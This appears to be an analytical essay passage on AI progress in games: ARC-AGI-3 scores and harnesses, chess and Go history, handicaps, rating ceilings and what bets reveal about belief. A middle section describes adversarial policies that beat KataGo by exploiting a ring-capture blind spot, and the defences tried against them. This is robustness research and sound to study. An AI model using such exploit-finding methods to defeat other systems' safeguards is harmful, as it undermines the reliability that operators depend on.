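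The Next Web also found that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. On the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already shown that the same restriction lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, which rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two memory features switched on. The test conditions therefore caused part of the gap that people saw in the spring and summer.

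It is debatable which harness gives a fairer comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human tests. But the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users and weren't developed for the test, as long as testers state the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses made specifically for these games.

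Only the Standard scores are comparable over time, but the adapter result is probably more informative about what Astra could do in September. Someone who bet in July that a model would reach 95% by the end of the year would have won on 3 September under one harness, while the bet would still have been open under the other.

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement that OpenAI published. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra was a general intelligence, since the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

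Counting actions may favour the model somewhat. The testers earned money for finishing games within a limited session, so they had reason to play quickly but little reason to save moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often faster for a person than thinking it through. The testers also cost much less than the model. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid a tester about $13 per game attempted, plus any bonus.

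### How unfamiliar were the games?

A company can make new games more familiar to its model by training it on similar ones. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static grid puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning without having been told it, so it had apparently seen many such puzzles before.

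Enough training on imitation ARC games would make a general-purpose model more like a specialised program. Opus 5 and Astra both appeared after the format was public, so their makers could have trained them this way, but the timing doesn't show that either company did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently in unfamiliar games.

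Specialised methods had an early advantage. In a preview competition in summer 2025, the winning entry was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far more than any language model scored at the release in March. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the games were different, but the network contained no information about the world beyond these games.

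Hand-made harnesses did even better on games their makers knew. One built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore keeps such scores off its official list. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, have since reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with a harness they describe as minimal and general-purpose. If that result holds on games the makers had not seen, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the official scores came from memory and tools.

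### Longer games and stronger opponents

In the human tests of ARC-AGI-3, the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Commercial games take much longer, but the evidence about how models play them is less systematic. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, and Strands Agents mentions a similar claim by Anthropic for its model Fable 5. The human standard here is an ordinary player who finishes the game, as many children have. FireRed came out in 2004, and there are many guides to it online.

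GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten the card game Slay the Spire and the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. It then completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a better test of learning because the game came out after the model's training data ended. But this was a single demonstration, the first Slay the Spire is well documented, and nobody compared the model with people, so we can conclude only that it did what a competent player can do.

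The same model finished FireRed but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where people had solved every game without having seen it before. A game's apparent length or complexity is therefore a poor predictor of whether a general-purpose model can play it. Having game guides in the training data and being able to remember earlier discoveries both seem to matter more.

NetHack, a dungeon game with many ways to die, was much harder for the models of 2024. Paglieri and colleagues included it that year in BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models. The best model made less than 2% progress on a scale based on records of human play. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is only weak evidence about Astra. Kaggle has since added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to its Game Arena, where models mainly play each other. Winning there shows which model is better, but the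 best model at poker could still lose to a good amateur.

General-purpose models have played hardly any recent matches against top players of deep games, so the gap between them is mostly unmeasured. The quick progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it could shrink fast. If a model can work out the rules of a new game in half the actions an ordinary person needs, it should also need less practice to reach a decent level.

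An ARC game has no opponent who adapts. The hard part is discovering how the game works, whereas a chess player knows the rules from the start and spends years learning to play well. Playing a thousand games doesn't automatically make a language model stronger, because it loses what it learns unless it keeps notes or someone trains it on the results. A fairer test of the general gap would give a model and some strong players the same newly invented game and a few months to practise it.

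Such a test would need a rule on whether the model may write code. Astra wrote new software for each ARC game in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own programs. For the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. A model with the same freedom in chess could write an alpha-beta search and use it to choose moves. The general gap would then depend on how good a chess program the model could write, and it might close long before the model could play well unaided.

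## What counts as surpassing top humans, and what happens to the lead afterwards

People who say that a program has surpassed top humans may mean that it won a match against one of them, that it is stronger on average, with an expected score above 50%, or that it almost never loses. The most demanding meaning is that it has no weakness a well-prepared human could exploit. A program can meet one of these standards years before another, so two people betting on "superhuman" play could disagree about who won.

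A program surpasses top human players when it is stronger than they are on average, whoever wins a particular match. How far it must lead to almost never lose depends on how often games end in draws. Without draws, a program that loses 1% of its games leads by 798 rating points. If 90% of games are draws and the program wins the rest, it never loses, but it scores only 55% of the points and leads by 35 rating points.

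No rating can show that a program lacks exploitable weaknesses. Write s(q) for the program's expected score against a person who plays in style q. Then

stronger on average: the average of s(q) over the styles top humans normally use is above 50%

no exploitable weakness: s(q) is at least 50% for every style a person could prepare

Ratings measure the average and may miss a style that nobody has tried yet.

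### Chess from 1996 to 2006

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. An improved version beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The score implies a lead of 58 Elo points, but six games are too few to establish such a small difference. If the two had been equally strong and half of all games ended in draws, Deep Blue would have had a 39% chance of winning the match.

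AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov doesn't imply it had a higher rating than he did. On its reading of the Swedish list, programs didn't overtake the top humans until 2006. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue, so nobody could collect more games.

Later matches also suggest that programs overtook the top humans after 1997. In 2002 and 2003, Kramnik and Kasparov drew all three of their matches against programs running on ordinary commercial computers. The 18 games were split 9–9, which implies a rating gap of zero, give or take about 110 points. In two team matches in 2004 and 2005, programs scored 16½ out of 24 against grandmasters, which implies a lead of 137 rating points, though not all of the humans were among the world's best. Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, 4–2 in 2006. Programs on ordinary computers therefore probably overtook the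 top players, on average, between 2003 and 2006, which roughly fits the date from the rating list.

Chess programs began to almost never lose to top humans at about the same time. The last human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions seems to be Ruslan Ponomariov's over Fritz in November 2005. But serious matches on even terms largely stopped after 2006, so top humans have had few chances to win another.

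It therefore took chess programs eight or nine years to get from a match win over the champion to almost never losing. In *Human level far below the optimum*, a discussion on a forum for Go players, bayu (2017) put the time at ten years for chess and less than a year for Go. One reply attributed the slower progress in chess to draws, which let the weaker side avoid losing. Draws helped Kramnik in 2006, when he drew four of the six games, but they can't explain why humans were still winning games in 2005. Another reply pointed out that IBM left chess as soon as it had won, whereas DeepMind enlarged its Go team. This seems the better explanation, because the programs after Deep Blue had far less computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, compared with three million for Kasparov's opponent in January 2003.

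The matches are weaker evidence about exploitable weaknesses, because they don't rule out one that nobody had looked for. In 2002 Kramnik won two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that Fritz's search could not detect. He tried the same approach in 2006 and won no games, so either that weakness had shrunk or the program had become strong enough to make up for it.

### Match conditions that change the verdict

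Hardware affected when chess programs surpassed top humans, but only by a few years. In the 2004 team match, Fritz scored 3½ out of 4 on a laptop processor. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Its performance rating was 2898, though its opponents were far weaker than Kasparov.

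The speed of play mattered too. In 1994 the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament, three years before Deep Blue's win. In 1998 Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3. The program scored 4½ out of 6 in the fast games but only half a point out of 2 at tournament speed. Two slow games are very little evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because time pressure weakens people's play more than programs'.

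In real-time games, a program can also win by reacting and clicking faster than humans, unless its developers cap its actions, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar. The form of input matters too. OpenAI Five received the game state as numbers. If a program instead had to watch a monitor through a physical camera, it would also have to recognize images, and programs might fail that test for years after they had become better than humans at strategy.

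How much the human may study the program is probably the most important condition for distinguishing the meanings of "surpassing". In 1997 Kasparov could not see Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and modify the program between games. In 2002 Kramnik practised against a copy of Fritz for months, and the developers could not change the code in the meantime. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could stop for the night and analyse the position with his copy. The 4–4 result is therefore weaker evidence of how strong Fritz was against an unprepared champion than of how well it stood up to study. Practice may also partly explain why Arimaa defenders won two of their last three games against Sharp.

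A match against an unfamiliar opponent is a fair test of which side is stronger on average. Finding exploitable weaknesses takes long study of a program that doesn't change, and the most thorough study of this kind used another program to search for them.

### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program by David Wu, who had earlier written Sharp. It learned by self-play and combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that KataGo was superhuman above 128 visits. They rated it at 4500 with 512 visits, 655 points above the top human's 3845. The estimate rests on a chain of matches between programs and an assumption about how one of them would do against the best human, so it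 could be off by a few hundred points.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so its training did not push it to imitate KataGo's play. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the numbers inside it. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

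The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Human players would regard it as a technicality. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new adversary found a real weakness in its play. The adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A human player would see the danger and could easily defend.

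| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none (repaired version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (repaired version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical solution, because at ten million visits KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also let it search a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it still chose a losing move every time.

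The adversary plays Go badly. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a weak amateur grade, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Yet on the Elo scale, a score of 97.3% against KataGo would put it 623 points above a program that is already hundreds of points ahead of the best human. The scale fails here because a single number cannot capture a player's strength against every opponent.

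A person can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that the team did not run. The 95% interval for his chance of winning is about 70% to 99%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. He also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, though a professional given nine stones would expect to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the method against several top programs.

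But a computer had found the idea. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and amateurs had used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People betting on whether "a prepared human" can beat a program should therefore agree on whether computers may help with the preparation.

### How later defences fared

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

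Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead evaluates a position by combining information from small areas of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe that fails for large rings.

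| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
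| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. The newly trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat, though it rarely won once the defender searched more. A new attack, the "gift" attack, leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. A human expert could reproduce several of the attacks, including the ones against the transformer.

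The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither copy learns to exploit it. Training against a varied population of programs, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, might help, but they did not test this in Go.

The attacks disprove the claim that KataGo had no exploitable weakness, but it is still stronger than top humans when averaged over the ways people normally play. A professional who didn't know the attack would still lose nearly every game. In a match for money, though, a professional would be foolish not to use it, and I would have bet on the human against the KataGo of 2022. Whether a program is stronger on average therefore depends on what its opponents know, which a single published paper can change.

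People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost to such a trick would probably avoid it in the next game, while a frozen program repeats the mistake until somebody retrains it.

### Ratings and handicaps after the crossing

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. According to AI Impacts, the highest rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. This is close to the long-run rate before they passed humans. Progress seems to have slowed after that, since the top rating in May 2022 was 3591, only 33 points higher. That is 709 points above Carlsen's record, although the two ratings come from separate pools of players.

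Handicap games avoid the problem of separate pools because people play directly against the programs. In 2008 Rybka played Vadim Milov, then ranked 28th in the world, with several handicaps. Milov won narrowly when Rybka gave up a pawn and the first move, and again when Rybka started without a rook and he started without a minor piece. In 2020 the program Komodo started without a knight against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

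Leela Chess Zero did much better with the same handicap a few years later. In early 2024 its developers, writing on the project's blog as Lc0, described over 1,800 games in which Leela had played people on Lichess without one of its knights. They estimated its strength by comparing its results with its opponents' ratings:

| Speed | Leela's estimated FIDE rating without a knight |
|---|---|
| Rapid (five minutes plus five seconds a move, or slower) | 2630 |
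| Blitz (three to five minutes, plus a few seconds a move) | 2700 |
| Bullet (one minute plus one second a move) | off the human scale |

In bullet games, Leela won 178, drew two and lost none against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560. In rapid games, a player with Carlsen's current rating of 2804 would be expected to score about 73% against an opponent rated 2630. Leela's lead over the very best humans was therefore somewhat less than a knight in rapid, and it was close to a knight in blitz. Few of Leela's opponents had FIDE ratings of 2500 or more, so the estimates are less reliable at the highest ratings. Playing without a rook lowered Leela's estimated rapid rating to between 2300 and 2500.

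The handicap that programs could give grew from roughly a pawn in 2008 to almost a knight in 2024, which suggests that their lead grew a good deal. But some of the change reflects better play with a handicap, which is a separate skill. A program that assumes perfect replies will rate every line as lost when it is a knight down, so it may not choose the moves that are hardest to answer. Leela's developers set it to assume a weaker opponent and adjusted the settings several times. These changes would help it little in even games against other programs.

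Evidence about handicaps against Go professionals is thinner. Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with a match against HanDol, a Korean program. With a two-stone handicap, he won one game and lost another. A participant in bayu's discussion estimated that one stone is worth 230 Elo points among strong players, but noted that the figure was controversial. At that rate, KataGo's estimated lead of 655 points in 2022 would be worth nearly three stones. These estimates are consistent with a growing lead but too rough to establish one.

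### Why ratings bunch together near perfect play

No player can be stronger than a perfect one, so at some point a program's rating has to level off. Ratings can also level off while the program is still making fewer mistakes each year. Suppose that perfect play leads to a draw and that a player makes a losing mistake in a fraction e of games. If neither player errs, or both do, the game is a draw. The player with the lower error rate then has

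expected score = 1/2 + (e of the opponent − e of the player) / 2

Suppose a program halves its error rate with each new version and we measure each version against the one before:

| Error rate | Expected score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 60% | 70 |
| 20% to 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 10% to 5% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 51.25% | 9 |

Each version removes half of the remaining mistakes, but the rating gain also halves. A player who errs in 10% of games is only 35 points below perfection in this model. Small recent gains on a chess rating list could therefore mean that programs have stopped improving, or that most games between them now end in draws. Testers reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced openings, which is one reason gains from different tests are hard to compare.

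Draughts is the extreme case of a game in which a program can be impossible to beat without being far ahead on the rating scale. In 2007 the developers of Chinook proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Tinsley had already drawn all six games of the 1994 match, so even a perfect program might have had only a small rating lead over him.

In Go, a half-point in the scoring usually rules out draws, but perfect play still sets a ceiling on ratings. One participant in bayu's discussion suggested that a program that misses the best move once in a thousand moves might still score 45% against a perfect player, which would put it 35 rating points behind. Another argued that differences in handicap would shrink sooner than differences in rating. Near perfect play, a tiny advantage may be enough to win almost every game, so one player could be 1,000 points ahead of another and still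 be unable to give a one-stone handicap. A lead could therefore keep growing in rating points while hardly changing in stones.

Nobody knows how close today's programs are to perfect play in chess or Go. In the same discussion, someone put chess programs 400 to 800 points away from it in 2017 but gave no source when asked. Otake Hideo, a leading Go professional, supposedly said that he could play God with a three-stone handicap. If that were right, KataGo's lead of nearly three stones over top humans would leave it little room to improve, but neither number is reliable enough to support that conclusion.

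### Human play after AlphaGo

People can learn from the programs that beat them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of professional moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016. Players also made more novel moves, and these became better on average. Copying can explain part of the improvement, since professionals now memorise openings that programs recommend. Moves in the program's style would also tend to score well because the program graded them.

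In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured a change in style. They treated each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. To find the links, they had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board, added a stone at random, and checked which predictions changed together. They call the network's largest eigenvalue "tension", and it is high when many parts of the board depend on each other.

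Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from programs to leave more of the board unresolved. This is plausible for the years after 2016, but it doesn't explain the rise from 2008 well, because the best programs were then still at amateur level and professionals had little reason to imitate them.

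Higher tension also does not mean better play. Beginners produce more of it than professionals because they fight over every stone, and random moves produce a lot as well. The study's data on mistakes are more relevant to the gap. In balanced positions, the human error rate rises steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions than they used to, but still handle them worse than programs do.

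Professionals can improve and still fall further behind. AlphaGo's win over Lee implied a lead of about 241 points, though with a wide margin of error because they played only five games. By 2022, KataGo's estimated lead was 655 points with only 512 visits per move, even though its human opponents had spent several years learning from programs. The lead would shrink only if programs improved more slowly than the people learning from them.

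## What accepting a bet says about belief

Long before a program overtakes top humans in a game, people disagree about when it will happen, and some of them bet on it. Because they lose money if they are wrong, an observer can infer something about their beliefs from the stakes they accept. The inference gives only a limit on the probability they assign to their prediction, and that limit depends on why they bet.

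### The basic bound

Suppose Anna risks an amount a to win an amount b if some event happens. If she thinks the event has probability p, her expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × a

If she cares only about the expected gain, she accepts when it is zero or more. Rearranging gives

p ≥ a / (a + b)

Ben takes the other side and risks b to win a if the event doesn't happen. By the same reasoning, he must believe p ≤ a/(a + b). This fraction is the bet's implied probability, at which neither side expects to gain.

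Suppose Anna bets Ben £100 against his £300 that a program will beat the world champion of some game in a match by the end of 2035. The implied probability is 100/400, or 25%, so Anna must think the chance is at least 25% and Ben must think it is at most 25%. Their estimates could be 26% and 24%, or 95% and 0%, so we can't infer from the bet how far apart they are.

More offers can narrow the range. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the classic method of finding the most a person would pay for a bet that returns £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Anna's bet amounts to buying 400 of these at 25p each. If she would still buy at 35p but not at 40p, her belief probably lies between 35% and 40%. Public bets rarely come with this information, because the two sides stop once they agree on odds.

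The limit also applies only to the event as the bet defines it. Ben could expect programs to be stronger than the champion by 2033 and still bet against a win by 2035, because he doubts that anyone will organise the match. Under the Arimaa contest's format, a program exactly as strong as the defenders had only one chance in eight of winning the prize, so betting against it didn't require believing that humans were stronger.

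### From a bet to a date

To get a date out of a bet, we need an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. The simplest is that the event has the same chance h of happening in every year in which it hasn't happened yet:

chance within t years = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance within ten years is 10%, then h is about 1.05% a year. The median date, by which the chance reaches 50%, is

10 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 66 years away

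Someone who risks £900 to win £100 by betting that no program will win within ten years must put the chance of a program winning in that time at 10% or less. If they also assume that the yearly chance of a first win stays constant, their median estimate for that win is at least 66 years away.

A constant chance is a poor description of a gap that is steadily closing, since a program that is 500 points behind has almost no chance this year and a good one later. Other assumptions give very different medians for the same 10% within ten years:

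| Assumption | Median |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 66 years |
| Yearly chance grows in proportion to the time that has passed | 26 years |
| Date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years | 15 years |
| 40% chance that it never happens, otherwise a constant yearly chance | 98 years |

A ten-year bet doesn't show whether a person believes in a constant yearly chance of a program winning or in the bell curve. When the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years, he took no position on the eleventh year. A second bet with a later deadline would help far more than higher stakes on the first. If both views give a 10% chance within ten years, the constant yearly chance implies 19% within twenty, while the bell curve implies 89%.

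### Risk aversion

The basic bound assumes that a person values every pound equally, but most people care more about losing half their savings than about gaining the same amount. Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of a person's wealth. With logarithmic utility, a common choice, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

If a person with logarithmic utility stakes a fraction f of their wealth at even odds, the bet is acceptable when

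p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f) ≥ 0

Solving for p gives the lowest belief at which the person would accept:

| Share of wealth at stake | Lowest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 63.1% |
| 90% | 78.2% |

Risk aversion therefore doesn't undermine the bound for a person who accepts. Someone who stakes half their wealth at even odds must believe p is at least 63%, so the ordinary bound of 50% still holds but is lower than it could be. Risk aversion matters more when someone refuses. A person who believes p is 60% would turn down the same bet, so an observer would be wrong to infer from the refusal that they believe p is below 50%. The bound can fail for people who enjoy gambling, since they may accept a bet on which they expect to lose.

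Small stakes reduce the distortion. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) consider it reasonable to treat utility as linear when little money is involved, and in the table a stake of 1% of wealth moves the limit by only a quarter of a percentage point. But the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in the 1920s that people may not bother to think about trifles. A professor who bets £10 on a match in 2035 has little financial reason to get the probability right.

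### Publicity, influence and delay

People also bet to attract attention. If Anna values the publicity at £60 whether she wins or loses, her £100 stake is in effect only £40, and the lower limit on her belief falls from 25% to 10%. If she values the publicity at £100 or more, there is no lower limit.

Reputation often depends on who wins. Suppose Anna and Ben are both well-known experts, and each would pay £2,000 to be seen as right and another £2,000 to avoid being seen as wrong. The limit then becomes (100 + 2,000)/(400 + 4,000), or about 48%. Anna must think the chance is at least that high, and Ben must think it is no higher. Ben could think the chance is 40% and still put up £300 against £100, because the money is a small part of what he stands to gain or lose. For prominent people, we may therefore learn less from the odds of a small bet than from which side they chose.

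Bettors can sometimes influence the result. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, discuss a person who is confident of falling asleep tonight but would lie awake if money depended on it. A bettor cares about the chance of the event if they make the bet, which may differ from its chance if they don't. In a match between a champion and a program, betting on their own side gives the champion a new reason to train and the programmer a new reason to work on the program.

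When a bettor has strong influence over the outcome, even the odds she accepts are no guide to her beliefs. Suppose a programmer thinks her program has a 20% chance of winning if she leaves it alone and a 50% chance if she spends a year on it, which would cost her £10,000 in lost income. She refuses to stake £100 against £300, because 20% is too low and the bet is too small to pay for a year's work. If the stakes are £20,000 against £60,000, she accepts and does the work, with an expected gain of £10,000, although her beliefs and the odds are the same as before. Rabinowicz and Eriksson trace a version of this argument to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who pointed out that a bet on one's own action is attractive if the gain is large enough, whatever the odds.

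Delay matters most when the parties hand over their stakes at the start. If the £400 earns no interest for ten years while savings earn 4% a year, Anna's £100 could have grown to £148. She should accept only if p × £400 is at least £148, which raises her limit to 37%. Ben should refuse even if he is certain to win, because his £300 could have grown to £444. If few people will bet against programs at long odds, the reason may therefore be only that the bet ties up their money.

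If nobody pays until the bet is over, delay has a smaller effect. Anna collects as soon as a program wins, but Ben has to wait for the deadline. If a win would come after five years, a 4% interest rate lowers the implied probability from 25% to about 22%.

A bettor also has to trust the other side to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers argue that the price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens and the prize is paid. If Anna thinks Ben has a 20% chance of defaulting, she should bet only if she thinks her chance of winning is at least 29%, instead of 25%. The risk of not being paid grows with a longer deadline, since either of them may die, go broke or forget.

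### Money worth more in one outcome

A professional player whose income from teaching would halve if programs overtook top humans may make a small bet on the program without believing that it is likely to win. An extra pound would be worth more to the player after that loss of income, so the bet works like insurance.

Let m₁ be the value of an extra pound if the event happens and m₀ its value if it doesn't. For a small bet, the condition for accepting becomes

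p × m₁ × b ≥ (1 − p) × m₀ × a

With logarithmic utility, halving the player's wealth doubles the value of a pound. The player would therefore accept an even-odds bet on the program if they thought its chance of winning was above one third. An observer who ignored the insurance would conclude that the player thought the chance was at least one half. The same player would bet on a human win at even odds only if more than two-thirds sure of it.

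*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), a chapter based on work by Kadane and Robert Winkler, examines three ways of getting a person to state a probability: lotteries, scoring rules that pay more for accurate forecasts, and promissory notes that pay if an event happens. All three recover the person's true belief if their utility is linear in money. If it isn't, and the person has other stakes in the event, all three can give a wrong answer. If the person has no other stakes, lotteries still work, and the other two methods become accurate as the payments shrink towards zero.

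Small stakes remove ordinary risk aversion, but people may still bet to insure themselves against a bad outcome. Nau and McCardle (1991) treat the probabilities we can observe in markets as products of people's beliefs and the value they place on money in each outcome. To separate the two, we have to know something about the bettor's life. This is a serious problem when the bettors are programmers or professional players, who know the most about the game and often have the most to gain or lose.

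In extreme cases, the event being bet on would make money worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* mentions a man in Britain who, at the time of the 1999 solar eclipse, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have spent the winnings, so we can't infer from his stake how likely he thought the end of the world was.

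### One-sided prizes

A sponsor who offers a one-sided prize promises to pay L if a program wins and receives nothing if it doesn't. The sponsor can't gain money from this offer, so they must have another reason to make it, and any inference about their belief depends on how much that reason is worth to them.

Suppose publicity is the reason, and the sponsor values it at V whether or not anyone wins. The sponsor expects to gain from the offer when V − pL is positive, or

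p < V / L

If a sponsor offers a $10,000 prize and the publicity is worth $2,000, the sponsor must think the chance of paying is below 20%. If the publicity is worth $10,000 or more, the sponsor would make the offer even when certain of having to pay, so the offer puts no upper limit on the sponsor's estimate of that chance. Outsiders rarely know how much the publicity is worth to the sponsor, and sponsors may not know precisely either.

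A sponsor may also want the program to win, perhaps to encourage better software. If a win is worth W to the sponsor, the net cost of paying is only L − W. The limit then becomes V/(L − W), and it disappears once W reaches L. A sponsor who offers a large prize may therefore think success is almost impossible, or may hope to bring it about soon.

A prize raises the chance that a program will win, because it gives programmers a reason to try. The limit on the sponsor's estimate therefore applies to the chance of a win with the prize on offer. Suppose a sponsor thinks a program has a 5% chance of winning without a prize and a 15% chance with one. If the publicity is worth $2,000, the sponsor offers $10,000, because 15% is below the limit of 20%. If the publicity is worth only $1,000, the limit falls to 10% and the sponsor makes no offer, despite being almost certain that no program would win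 without a prize.

A prize also has no one on the other side who would lose money by misjudging the odds. The closest equivalent is a programmer who competes for it. Someone who gives up $3,000 worth of time for a $10,000 prize, with no other reason to do the work, must think the chance of winning is at least 30%. But programmers usually have other reasons. Wu, for example, had written an undergraduate thesis on Arimaa four years before his program won, so his hours would be a poor measure of his confidence.

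### Ramsey and de Finetti

Despite these distortions, the idea that bets measure belief has a strong philosophical basis. Ramsey saw a belief as something people act on, and every decision as a kind of bet. A person who takes a bus to the station bets that it will arrive before the train leaves. We can therefore learn how strongly someone believes something from the risks they take, without relying on what they say or feel.

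The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Naming such a price is much more demanding than accepting one side of a public bet, so Anna's £100 stake measures her belief only loosely, by limiting what her probability could be.

De Finetti and Ramsey also used bets to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Suppose Anna thinks a program's first win has a 30% chance of coming by 2030, a 30% chance of coming from 2031 to 2035, and only a 50% chance of coming by 2035. For each of the two shorter periods, she will pay up to 30p for a ticket that returns £1 if the first win comes then. She will also sell, for 50p, a ticket that returns £1 if it comes at any time by 2035. Someone who sells her both short tickets and buys the long one gains 10p immediately,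 and the later payments cancel out whatever happens. Philosophers call this set of bets a Dutch book.

The argument shows that Anna's beliefs about different dates are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. A person can avoid every Dutch book and still be badly mistaken about when programs will win.

A fair price may not exist. Anna might buy at 20p and sell at 40p but refuse to do either at prices in between, because she has no precise opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that people may place bets to misrepresent their opinions. One proposed fix is to define belief by the odds a person considers fair, whether or not they would bet at them. This avoids many of the practical problems but loses the main attraction of measuring belief by bets, which is that an outsider can observe them.

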